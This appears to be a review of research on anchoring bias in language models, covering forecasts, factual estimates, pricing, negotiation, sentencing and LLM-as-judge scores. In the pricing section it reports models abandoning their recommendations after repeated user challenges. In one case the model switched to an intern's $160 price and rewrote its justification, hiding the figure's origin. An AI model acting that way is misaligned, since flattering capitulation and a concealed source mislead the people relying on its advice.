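A tester can combine the invariance and negation checks by asking the model for P(A) and P(not A) in separate conversations, with the same irrelevant anchor in both prompts. Suppose the unanchored answers are 30% and 70%, the anchor is 88, and each answer moves a tenth of the way towards it. P(A) rises to 35.8% and P(not A) to 71.8%, for a total of 107.6%. With an anchor of 12, the answers fall to 28.2% and 64.2%, for a total of 92.4%.

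If k is the anchoring index and X is the anchor written as a probability, the sum is

P(A) + P(not A) = 1 + k(2X − 1)

An anchor of 50% leaves the sum at 1 no matter how strong the pull is, so the test needs anchors well away from 50%. Using both a high and a low anchor is better than relying on one sum, because a model that tends to say yes may give estimates that sum to more than 1 even without an anchor. Dividing the difference between the two sums by twice the gap between the anchors gives k, which here is 0.152/1.52, or 0.1.

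The sum also helps to distinguish two kinds of shift.

| Effect of 88 in both prompts | P(A) | P(not A) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Both answers move towards 88 | 35.8% | 71.8% | 107.6% |
| The model treats 88% as evidence for A | 35.8% | 64.2% | 100% |

The answers in the last row are right if the anchor is a surveyor's figure but wrong if it is a random number. The negation check can't detect this mistake because the two answers still agree with each other. Only a comparison with the answers given with the low anchor would reveal it.

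Andrews and Sarkar ran a similar experiment on gpt-oss-120b. They showed the model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, about 14 related events for the next day, such as a return above or below a given level. Some prompts also contained a note from the person requesting the forecast. Irrelevant details in these notes raised the guaranteed profit up to tenfold. The note "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" caused a statistically significant increase. One of the largest increases came from a note in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

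Incoherence in the presence of the gut-feeling note is weaker evidence of a fault than it may appear. The same note accompanied every question, so the person seemed to believe in one session that an event had a 70% chance, and in another that its opposite did. A model that gave each guess a little weight would produce probabilities that sum to more than 1, even if it updated correctly within each session. The phone battery note avoids this problem because the battery's charge is irrelevant to both events. However, a note about having had coffee that morning also increased incoherence, so extra text can have this effect even without a number. Changing the battery level from 70% to 30% would show how much of the effect is due to the number.

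The questions have to be asked in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 in one prompt without a note, the incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because the model could make its answers agree. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

### Forecasts made with a market price in view

Forecasters often see other people's expectations, such as prices on a prediction market. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5.1 used such prices in 856 markets on whether a company would mention a certain word in its next call with investors. The model also received news and a transcript of the company's previous call.

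| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, without the price | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.1, with the price as a further fact | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.1, told to start from the price and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% the updated forecast | 0.139 |

Seeing the market price made the forecasts more accurate, so a test that counted every shift towards the price as anchoring would have penalised an improvement. Traders have money at stake and may have information that the model lacks. GPT-5.1 probably gave the price too little weight, since copying the price would have produced better forecasts.

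Such numbers also helped in other experiments. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 events, then saw the median forecast of a human crowd and could revise their answers. Both became more accurate, but the prompt had told them that a single forecaster seldom beats a crowd. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that adding the market price to the prompt substantially improved a search-based forecaster. It scored 83.8 on market questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price scored 81.5, and the difference could be due to chance.

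*AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates how much weight a market price should get by finding the mixture of price and model forecast that best fits the outcomes. On a benchmark where the market was more accurate than the model, the best mixture gave about a third of the weight to the model and two-thirds to the price. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, adding the price did not improve the model's forecasts. Shifting an estimate two-thirds of the way to the price would therefore have been about right on the first benchmark but an error on ForecastBench.

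A model can become more accurate by copying the price without weighing it as evidence. Kim and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 only genuine prices, and a model that copied any percentage it saw would have scored 0.140, better than GPT-5.1 did. Two tests would detect copying without known outcomes. One attributes the same percentage to a random-number generator and measures source selectivity. The other asks for the probability that the event won't happen. If the price implies a 70% chance of the event, a copier will give 70% as the probability that it will happen and also as the probability that it won't.

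### Passing the checks with poor forecasts

Anchors have no effect on a model that always answers 50%, and its answers for an event and its negation always add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues note that such a model also passes the total probability check. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten checks, including conjunction. It fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, but the model gives 50% for both events happening together. It would also fail a check on three mutually exclusive outcomes, since its answers would total 150%.

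Those tests would not catch a model that gave fixed but coherent probabilities, such as 20% for a claim about any roof and 80% for the claim's negation, whatever the prompt said about the roof. To catch it, the tester has to add evidence that should change the answer, such as a note that an engineer has condemned the roof. For forecasts of real events, that evidence can be news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared how much small models' forecasts changed after a news item with how much a human crowd's forecast changed over the same period. The models' changes were much too small by that standard.

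A forecaster can respond to evidence and remain coherent but still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A bettor would need to know something about stocks to exploit its probabilities. Testers can find this error only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If 20 of 100 similar roofs need replacing, a forecaster that gave each a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.65, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and answering 20% would score 0.16. For a five-year forecast, the tester can score the model on similar questions that resolve within weeks, as long as the events happen after its training data ends. Good short-term scores are only indirect evidence about the longer forecast.

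## Results on factual estimation questions

Factual questions suit anchoring tests because the tester can look up the answer and see whether an irrelevant number made the estimate worse. But a model may recall the answer from its training data instead of estimating it. This happens more often with each generation of models, and it affects how to interpret nearly every result below.

### Questions written for language models

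SynAnchors, the question set from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, contains 100 questions. Human annotators wrote a few examples, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated many similar ones. The annotators selected from these, looked up the true values and gave the model feedback until they had enough good questions. They favoured questions that common models would be unlikely to answer correctly.

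Sixty of the questions include the anchor in a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Psychologists call this a semantic anchor. The other 40 use a purely numerical anchor, which has nothing to do with the question. For example, a prompt might contain a statement that a slot machine stopped on 114, followed by a question about what a pelican weighs in kilograms.

The researchers tested 11 models. In the table, a question counts as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and exceeded the paper's threshold, which was an index of 0.4 for semantic anchors and an average change of 20% for numerical ones.

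| Model | Index, semantic | Semantic questions anchored | Numerical questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
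| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

People's indices usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6, according to the paper. Six of the models were in that range or slightly above it, and the two reasoning models had the lowest indices. In eight of the models, numerical anchors affected fewer questions than semantic anchors did, which fits the finding that incidental numbers have little effect on people.

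Size explains only part of the pattern. Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B are about equally large, but their indices were 0.61 and 0.39, and GPT-4o mini did worse than three of the small open models. The reasoning models were also among the largest and newest in the test, so we can't tell from the table whether reasoning itself helped. DeepSeek-R1 may have had a further advantage because it drafted the questions, which may lean towards subjects covered in its training data.

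The figures for the smallest models are the least reliable. Four of the small models gave unusable answers in at least 10% of the semantic tests. Erratic answers also inflate the measure for numerical anchors, so some of the difference between Llama-3.2-1B's 68% and Qwen3-235B's 5% may reflect how much their answers vary.

Jhang reviewed the 60 semantic questions for a later experiment and found only 36 usable. Nineteen had no factual answer because they asked about matters like preferences or bargaining, three had ambiguous units or quantities, and two had clearly doubtful "true" values. Answers to the excluded questions can still show that an anchor moved an estimate, but not that it made the estimate less accurate. The semantic prompts also did not include a statement that the anchor was random, so a model could reasonably have treated 2,500 as a hint about the number of fjords.

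### Tracing the anchor through the network

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* also examines where in a network the anchor has its effect. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper uses causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. The first run is normal, and the second has a corrupted input. The third repeats the corrupted run but restores the normal internal values for one token at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, those values mattered to it.

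The test covered ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had anchored, six semantic and four numerical. In the semantic questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than the words that named the subject of the question. Restoring the model's own answer to the comparison question had hardly any effect. This is some evidence against the idea that a comparison question anchors the model mainly by committing it to "higher" or "lower", though it comes from six questions and one small model.

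The paper concludes that anchoring is shallow and that further context can dilute it, but causal tracing only weakly supports this. As a network processes a prompt, it copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Once the later tokens carry the anchor's influence, restoring the values at the anchor's position changes nothing, even if that influence lasts until the final layer. The result shows roughly when the information leaves the anchor's position, but not how strong or lasting its effect is.

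The researchers also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor in its written reasoning more often on questions where it anchored than on the others. They suggest that reasoning about other facts may have weakened the anchor's effect. But a model with little information about a subject has little besides the anchor to write about, so a lack of information could have caused both the mentions and the shift.

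### Random and reliable numbers in newer models

Jhang tested more recent models and, unlike SynAnchors, gave a source for each anchor. Jhang added 24 new questions to the 36 usable ones from SynAnchors, then used ten of the 60 for a trial run and the other 50 for the main test. Each question appeared without an anchor and with anchors a factor of 1.5 above and below the true value, which the prompt attributed to either a random-number generator or a reliable source. Each of these five versions was used twice, once asking for a single estimate and once for five weighted ones, which made ten prompts per question. The main analysis used one answer to each prompt.

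The table shows the results for single estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second column is the share of unanchored answers in the trial run that Jhang counted as already known to the model.

| Model | Known answers | Index, random numbers | Index, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
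| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 15% | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved towards the random numbers but moved almost halfway towards the same numbers from a reliable source. The models' source selectivity was 0.46 and 0.47. The source may not be the only reason for the difference, because Jhang describes a comparison question for the random numbers but not for the reliable ones.

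The evidence that Qwen3-8B adopted the random numbers is weak. Its index of 0.95 would mean almost complete adoption, but the interval runs from slightly below 0 to more than 2. Qwen3-8B also appears to have moved away from the reliable numbers, and it is hard to see why a model would follow a random-number generator but not a reference source. Random variation is a more likely explanation. The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, so if a model's two answers to a question happen to differ by a factor of ten, the index for that question is ln 10/ln 2.25, or 2.8. With only one answer per prompt, a few such questions can dominate the average. The index of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b is similarly weak evidence that it resisted the random numbers, because the interval includes almost everything from a full shift away from the anchor to a full shift towards it.

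### Why a null result on known facts does not show immunity

Jhang had planned four tests for each model. Two were to check whether random numbers shifted single estimates and whether reliable numbers shifted them more. The other two were to check whether the five-estimate format changed either result. This would have made 24 tests for the six configurations in the table, but only three went ahead.

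The plan dropped all four tests for any model that already gave too many correct answers in the trial run, because a small index would then be weak evidence of how the model handles uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit, which removed 12 tests. Jhang dropped two more tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three for gpt-oss-120b because simulations based on the trial data indicated that they were unlikely to detect an effect of the size that mattered. Qwen3-8B stayed in the experiment for description only. Jhang still reported the indices for all of these models but did not treat them as hypothesis tests.

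None of the three remaining tests was statistically significant. Two of them were for whether random numbers shifted the estimates of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and the p-values were 0.32 and 0.44. We can conclude very little from the gpt-oss-120b result because its interval is so wide. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the whole interval lies within 0.10 of zero, the threshold Jhang had chosen for a shift that matters, so random numbers probably had little effect on its average answer to these questions.

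However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could answer most of the questions behind that average from memory. If it knew 70% of the answers and anchors had no effect on those, an average index of 0.10, the top of the interval, would allow an index of about 0.33 on the remaining 30%. The same calculation for GPT-6.1 Sol, which knew about 80%, allows an index of more than 0.4, as high as many people's. These limits are rough because the 70% and 80% figures come from only ten trial questions. They show how much anchoring a test on known facts could miss, but either model's actual index on the questions it couldn't answer from memory may be far lower.

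Bose's index of 0 for gpt-oss-120b on known facts has the same weakness, since the model returned the anchor almost unchanged for invented quantities. A prompt that described the model as sceptical lowered the index for those quantities only from 0.95 to 0.90. A median can also stay at 0 when anchors change the model's answers on fewer than half of the questions.

When given the reliable source's figure, GPT-6.1 Sol probably also gave up some correct answers for ones that were wrong by a factor of 1.5. Its index was 0.43, but if it had kept its own answer whenever it knew the truth, the index could hardly have been above 0.2, even if it had fully adopted the source's figure on every other question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 probably did the same, since its index was 0.49 and the questions whose answers it didn't know could explain only 0.3.

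Whether this is a fault depends on how much weight a model should give to a source that the prompt calls reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved about a fifth of the way towards the source's figure at low reasoning effort and hardly at all at high effort, where it may have used the extra reasoning to check the figure against what it had learned. Its source selectivity at high effort was close to 0. That would normally suggest that a model does not distinguish evidence from noise, but here it could equally mean that the model identified the evidence as bad. Questions with unknown answers, or accurate reference figures, would avoid this ambiguity.

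### Asking for five estimates instead of one

Averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy, so Jhang tested whether a similar method would reduce anchoring in models. The model gave five estimates in one answer, each with a weight for how likely it was, and a program calculated the weighted average. In an example from another of Jhang's experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% for a statement, with a weighted average of 1.9%. It had answered 2% when asked for a single figure.

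With the new format, the index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, so these results don't show that the format reduces anchoring in Qwen3-8B or causes it in gpt-oss-120b. The interval for the change runs from about −2.0 to 0.7 in Qwen3-8B and from about −0.8 to 1.1 in gpt-oss-120b.

The format may instead have made the answers less erratic. The interval for gpt-oss-120b shrank to about a fifth of its former width and, at 0.03 to 0.42, no longer includes zero. Random numbers may have affected this model before, with the variation in its single answers hiding the effect. The change in how Qwen3-8B responded to reliable numbers is clearer. Its index rose from −0.37 to 0.60, and the interval for the difference, 0.18 to 1.93, excludes zero. But Jhang made many comparisons without correcting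 for chance findings, so this result needs to be replicated.

On a different task, the same format weakened the response to good evidence. Jhang described everyday decisions between two options and included a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. When the adviser recommended the other option instead, Qwen3-8B's probability that a given option was better changed by 64 points if it gave one estimate, but by only 36 if it gave five. The change fell from 50 to 27 points in gpt-oss-120b and stayed almost the same in GPT-6.1 Sol. The right size for this response is unknown, but a method that nearly halves it does not reduce anchoring alone.

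Asking for weights can also make answers less accurate. In a later experiment, Jhang gave four other configurations, mostly open models, problems whose exact probability follows from Bayes' rule. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for a single estimate, 7.8 for several estimates without weights and 10.5 for several with weights. Writing out the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.8. When Jhang ignored the weights and averaged the same estimates equally, the error changed by only about 0.05 points, so asking for weights made the estimates themselves less accurate.

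### Whether stronger models anchor less

SynAnchors suggests that larger models and reasoning models anchor less, and Jhang cites similar findings for reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that the stronger GPT models in their experiment consistently followed hints.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much the models know. For example, two models might both have an index of 0.4 when they are unsure and 0 when they know the answer. If one knows 20% of the answers in a test and the other knows 80%, their average indices will be 0.32 and 0.08. The second model will look four times as resistant, although both are equally susceptible when they have to estimate. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, link anchoring to a model's confidence, whether or not its answer is right,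 so even false beliefs held with confidence could produce this pattern.

Stronger models should therefore lose much of their advantage on questions that have no answer to remember. A test in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) fits this prediction. Kraishan put five anchoring questions from the management scenarios by Malberg and colleagues to seven models from around 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Every model's answers shifted towards the anchor, by 16% of the response scale on average. The smallest average shift was 11%, in the reasoning version of Qwen3, and the largest was 20%, in Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Of the six biases in the study, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people. The framing effect, for example, was reversed.

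Kraishan divided each shift by the length of the scale, whereas an anchoring index divides it by the distance to the anchor, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the SynAnchors figures. As in the original scenarios, the anchor came with an extra question about a plausible amount, so some of the shift may have been a sensible response to a hint.

Kraishan's results allow a better test of reasoning than SynAnchors because two of the models could answer the same questions with reasoning on or off, so differences in size or training data cannot explain a change between the two settings. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring or any of the other biases. Across all six biases and four pairs of models, the average bias was larger with reasoning by 3% of the scale, but this could easily have been chance.

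The models reasoned only briefly, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 620 tokens even with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 118 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 wrote more than 1,000, but Kraishan could not switch their reasoning off and had to compare them with sibling models. With only five anchoring questions, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. The study is good evidence that reasoning doesn't eliminate anchoring, but much weaker evidence that reasoning never helps.

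The meaning of the number also differs between studies. Lou and Sun presented some of their anchors as expert opinions, whereas Jhang described them as random. A capable model should adjust its estimate toward an expert's opinion but not toward a random number, so a finding that stronger models follow experts does not contradict a finding that they ignore random numbers. In Jhang's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol ignored numbers attributed to a random generator and moved 43% of the way toward those attributed to a reference source. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, which Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

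Studies can also disagree because they word their prompts differently. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that measured 11 biases in eight models and found only weak anchoring on factual quantities. For most of the biases, differences in prompt wording added more uncertainty than random variation in the answers did. Two studies that each use one wording could therefore rank the same models differently.

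The published figures do not yet show how anchoring has changed over time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has an index of 0.34 on SynAnchors, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an index of 0.02 in Jhang's test, which took 30 of its 50 questions from SynAnchors. But Jhang removed the questions without factual answers, told the model that the numbers were random and kept the sign of each index, while SynAnchors did none of these. Testing GPT-4o with Jhang's prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the models, but the comparison would still need questions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 can't answer from memory.

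## Results on prices, sentences, scores and doses

When a model is asked to recommend a price or a prison sentence, there is usually no correct answer for it to recall, so these tests largely avoid the main weakness of tests on factual questions. But the numbers in these requests tend to come from people who know something about the matter, such as a manager or an earlier reviewer. Few experiments on decisions have used a clearly irrelevant number.

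### Suggested prices

Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The brief gave the unit cost of $12, the target profit margin and the prices of competing shirts, which ran from $40 to $95 in the same category. When the prompt didn't suggest a price, the median recommendations over 1,000 runs were $65 and $58 respectively.

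In the other runs, the prompt included a sentence such as "An intern on the team suggested $78 to be the right price." The experiment combined eight suggested prices with seven sources, including a manager, another language model and the consulting firm McKinsey, and ran each combination 300 times. Cohen and Hage-Youssef report the shifts in dollars, which correspond to these anchoring indices:

| Suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
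|---|---|---|
| 20% below and above the model's usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 55% below and above it | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both models gave less weight to less believable suggestions, as a rational estimator would. But an extreme anchor can change the price noticeably even when the index is low. A suggestion of $1,000 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's price by an average of $5.55, or almost 10%, although this was only 0.6% of the distance to the anchor.

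None of these suggestions was irrelevant, because even an intern's opinion is some evidence. The models gave more weight to McKinsey than to an intern. For suggestions 20% from the usual price, Claude's index was 0.30 with the intern and 0.63 with McKinsey, and GPT-5.4 Mini's was 0.52 and 0.81. That order is sensible, but nobody knows the right weights. The experiment also had no random number for comparison, so it can't show how much of the shift would remain if the suggestion carried no information.

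Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that GPT-5.4 Mini hardly distinguished between sources when the suggestion was 20% above its usual price, since the price rose by about $11 whether the source was an intern or McKinsey. The similarity may result from comparing each answer with the baseline. When an intern suggested $58, the model's own median, its average price rose by $6, to about $63, so the sentence about the intern raised the price even without a higher number. The intern's high suggestion added only about $5 to that $63, while McKinsey's added almost $10 to the average price when McKinsey suggested $58. Comparing high and low suggestions from the same source avoids this problem.

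Cohen and Hage-Youssef report that making the brief less informative had little effect on the models' resistance. But in their figures, the index rose slightly when the brief omitted the target margin and customer acquisition cost, from 0.45 to 0.51 in Claude and from 0.69 to 0.78 in GPT-5.4 Mini. A rational adviser who knew less about the product would also give more weight to someone else's suggestion.

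The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Flash but left it out of the main analysis because its answers were unreliable and barely shifted in response to the suggestions. The results therefore come from two models that were known to respond to suggestions.

### "Are you sure?"

In a second experiment, the model first recommended a price without a suggested price in the prompt. The next message asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and gave the suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt that price, up to four increasingly assertive messages repeated it. The table shows how many conversations ended with exactly the suggested price.

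| Suggested price | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT-5.4 Mini, after one | GPT-5.4 Mini, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below usual | 99.6% | 100% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| 20% above usual | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| 55% above usual | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $10 | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

When the suggestion came before Claude's first answer, Claude gave exactly the suggested price in only 23% of runs for the lower moderate price and 15% for the higher. The suggestion was the same in both experiments, so a rational adviser should have given much the same price in each. The difference between them is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the first experiment alone, even though the correct weight for the suggestion is unknown.

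The challenge itself may carry some information, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" probably disagrees. But that hardly justifies Claude's change in one conversation, where it recommended $48 for a shirt and then switched to $160 because an intern suggested that price. Claude also changed its justification, first describing the shirt as a competitively priced basic and then placing it in the luxury category. A manager who read only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the figure came from the intern.

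Claude seldom compromised between its original price and the suggested one. For the two high prices that it did not always adopt immediately, nearly all its answers were either the suggested price or within $2 of its original price, so an average would describe its behaviour poorly. It was much more willing to accept $160 than $10, perhaps because a price below the unit cost guarantees a loss, while a high price can be defended as a luxury strategy.

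The follow-up message always combined a challenge with a number and a source. No version asked only "Are you sure?" or mentioned the price without challenging the answer, so the experiment can't show which part changed the answers. When the suggested price was 55% above the usual one, Claude adopted it 43% of the time if the source was an intern and 79% if it was McKinsey. Cohen and Hage-Youssef report that the source hardly mattered to Claude after a challenge, but that is true only of the moderate prices, where adoption was already close to 100%.

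### A smartwatch and second-hand goods

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) describes a smaller pricing test in which five models set the launch price of a smartwatch. Each model answered 20 times with a low anchor and 20 times with a high one. The index was 13.12% for GPT-4o, or 0.13 on the scale used above, and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar gave the same price every time, regardless of the anchor.

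Identical answers are weak evidence that the models are immune to irrelevant numbers. The test also used a single product, so the 200 queries show how stable the answers to one question were, not how the models price products in general. The paper's abstract describes the numbers as irrelevant without quoting them, and in a pricing task a number can easily look like a competitor's price or a target.

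In a negotiation, the anchor is plainly relevant. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models, each with its own target price, bargain over 161 items from online classified ads, twice for each item. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open with an offer above its target. This raised the agreed price in all four pairs of identical models, by 26% to 44% of the gap between the two sides' targets. With GPT-4o on both sides, sellers got almost exactly their target price on average.

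A buyer can infer something from an opening offer about what the seller will accept, so paying more after a high offer isn't necessarily an error. The instruction may also have changed how the seller bargained later on. In one example, the seller of a flat opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150 without the instruction, but opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450 with it. The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price by $300, so the buyer's response to the opening offer can't be the whole explanation. An experiment that fixed the seller's later replies in advance would isolate that response.

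Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but only one of the two they tested clearly supports this. They measured how much worse the buyer's deal became, as a fraction of the difference between its target and the most it should accept. The loss was 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.26 for QwQ, a reasoning model developed from it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost 0.40, no better than GPT-4o's 0.38. When the researchers told the buyers about the seller's tactic, the loss fell to 0.20 for o1 and disappeared for QwQ.

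In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers examined, a GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after the seller had started with a high price, even though it paid more. The buyers' reports therefore would not have revealed a problem. The researchers suggest that the buyer treated the seller's larger concession as a success.

### Dice and a shoplifting case

The clearest test of an irrelevant number is in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), which tested Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed for fast decisions by software. Jev gives a probability for each option on a list rather than writing text. The options here were prison sentences on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The prompt gave the sum of two dice that someone had tossed, then described a shoplifting case. The researchers collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12 and used the probabilities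 to calculate an average sentence.

The average sentence was 6.25 months after a dice sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a sum of 9. The difference of 0.30 months, or about nine days, gives an index of 0.05. Sentences fell slightly as the sum went from 2 to 4, then generally rose, reaching 6.81 months at 12. Jev can't simply have favoured the option that matched the dice, because 12 is above the top of the scale.

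Imperatrice and colleagues adapted this test from an experiment on people in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). With the same two sums, the lawyers who took part gave an average sentence of 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9, an index of 0.42. Jev seems about eight times as resistant as the lawyers, but the two procedures were quite different.

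In the experiment described in *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), junior lawyers with some courtroom experience themselves threw dice that were loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. Each participant wrote the total on a questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand in months, said whether that demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Although 79% said that the demand was not relevant to their decision, it still had a large effect on the sentences.

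The lawyers had to consider the number as a possible sentence, while in Jev's prompt it appeared only in a passing remark about dice. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that incidental numbers have little or no effect on people, so lawyers who read Jev's prompt might not have shifted their estimates at all. A fair comparison would give both the same prompt.

Other research on legal decisions supports the existence of an anchoring effect in people, but its estimated size varies between studies. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with an unanchored control group and 0.91 in those without one. The second figure is probably larger partly because those studies compared high anchors with low ones, which combines an upward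 and a downward shift. The paper also reports signs that journals had favoured positive results, and preliminary evidence that the anchor's relevance affects the size of the effect.

The interval around Jev's shift of 0.30 months is narrow, from 0.29 to 0.32, so the shift in this case was not due to chance. But all 5,500 responses concerned the same shoplifter, so they don't show how Jev would respond to other cases. Jev's confidence in the sentence was also low, never averaging more than 17.6% on a scale from 0, when the probabilities are about as spread out as they could be, to 100%, when they all fall on one option. The shift might be smaller in a case with a more obvious sentence.

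### Scores from an earlier reviewer

Companies increasingly use language models to score text written by other models, and a text that fails may return for a second review with its old score attached. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality.

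Each model scored the same texts under three conditions. The last column shows GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing.

| Condition | Information added to the prompt | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| No history | None | 5.00 |
| Revision | The text is a revision | 4.80 |
| Earlier score | The text is a revision, the number of the attempt, and an earlier score below 4 | 4.36 |

In the main comparison, seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the last condition, with the full history, than in the first. The drops ranged from 0.03 to 0.71 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score hardly changed.

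This total effect includes more than the effect of the earlier score. In the example, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.20 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision. The other 0.44 could come from the earlier score, the attempt number or the layout of the added lines. The researchers acknowledge that to separate these, they would need a version with the same lines but an unrelated number in place of the earlier score.

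A more direct check is whether a higher earlier score leads to a higher new one. On the piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 almost always gave a score beginning with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the presence of a failing score seems to have mattered more than its value. But on a summary about relativity, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27, an anchoring index of 0.27. If that trend continued above the tested range, an earlier score of 4.25 would produce a new score of about 4.29, close to the 4.25 that GPT-4.1 gave with no history. The value of the earlier score could therefore explain the whole drop on this text. The study gives this detail for only a few texts, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

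Kapetanovic and colleagues chose the earlier scores at random, which made them uninformative within the experiment, but the prompt presented them as genuine. A model could reasonably infer that a text with failing earlier scores is more likely to be weak. However, the model also had the text itself, and an earlier draft's score is limited evidence of a revised draft's quality. A drop of 0.71 points on a five-point scale therefore seems too large, although nobody has calculated how large it should be.

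The company behind the study found a similar effect with categories. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified and corrected 22% of them. It corrected 23% when told only that this was a revision, but 11% when also given the old, wrong label. The mention of revision therefore can't explain the drop.

### Counts of errors

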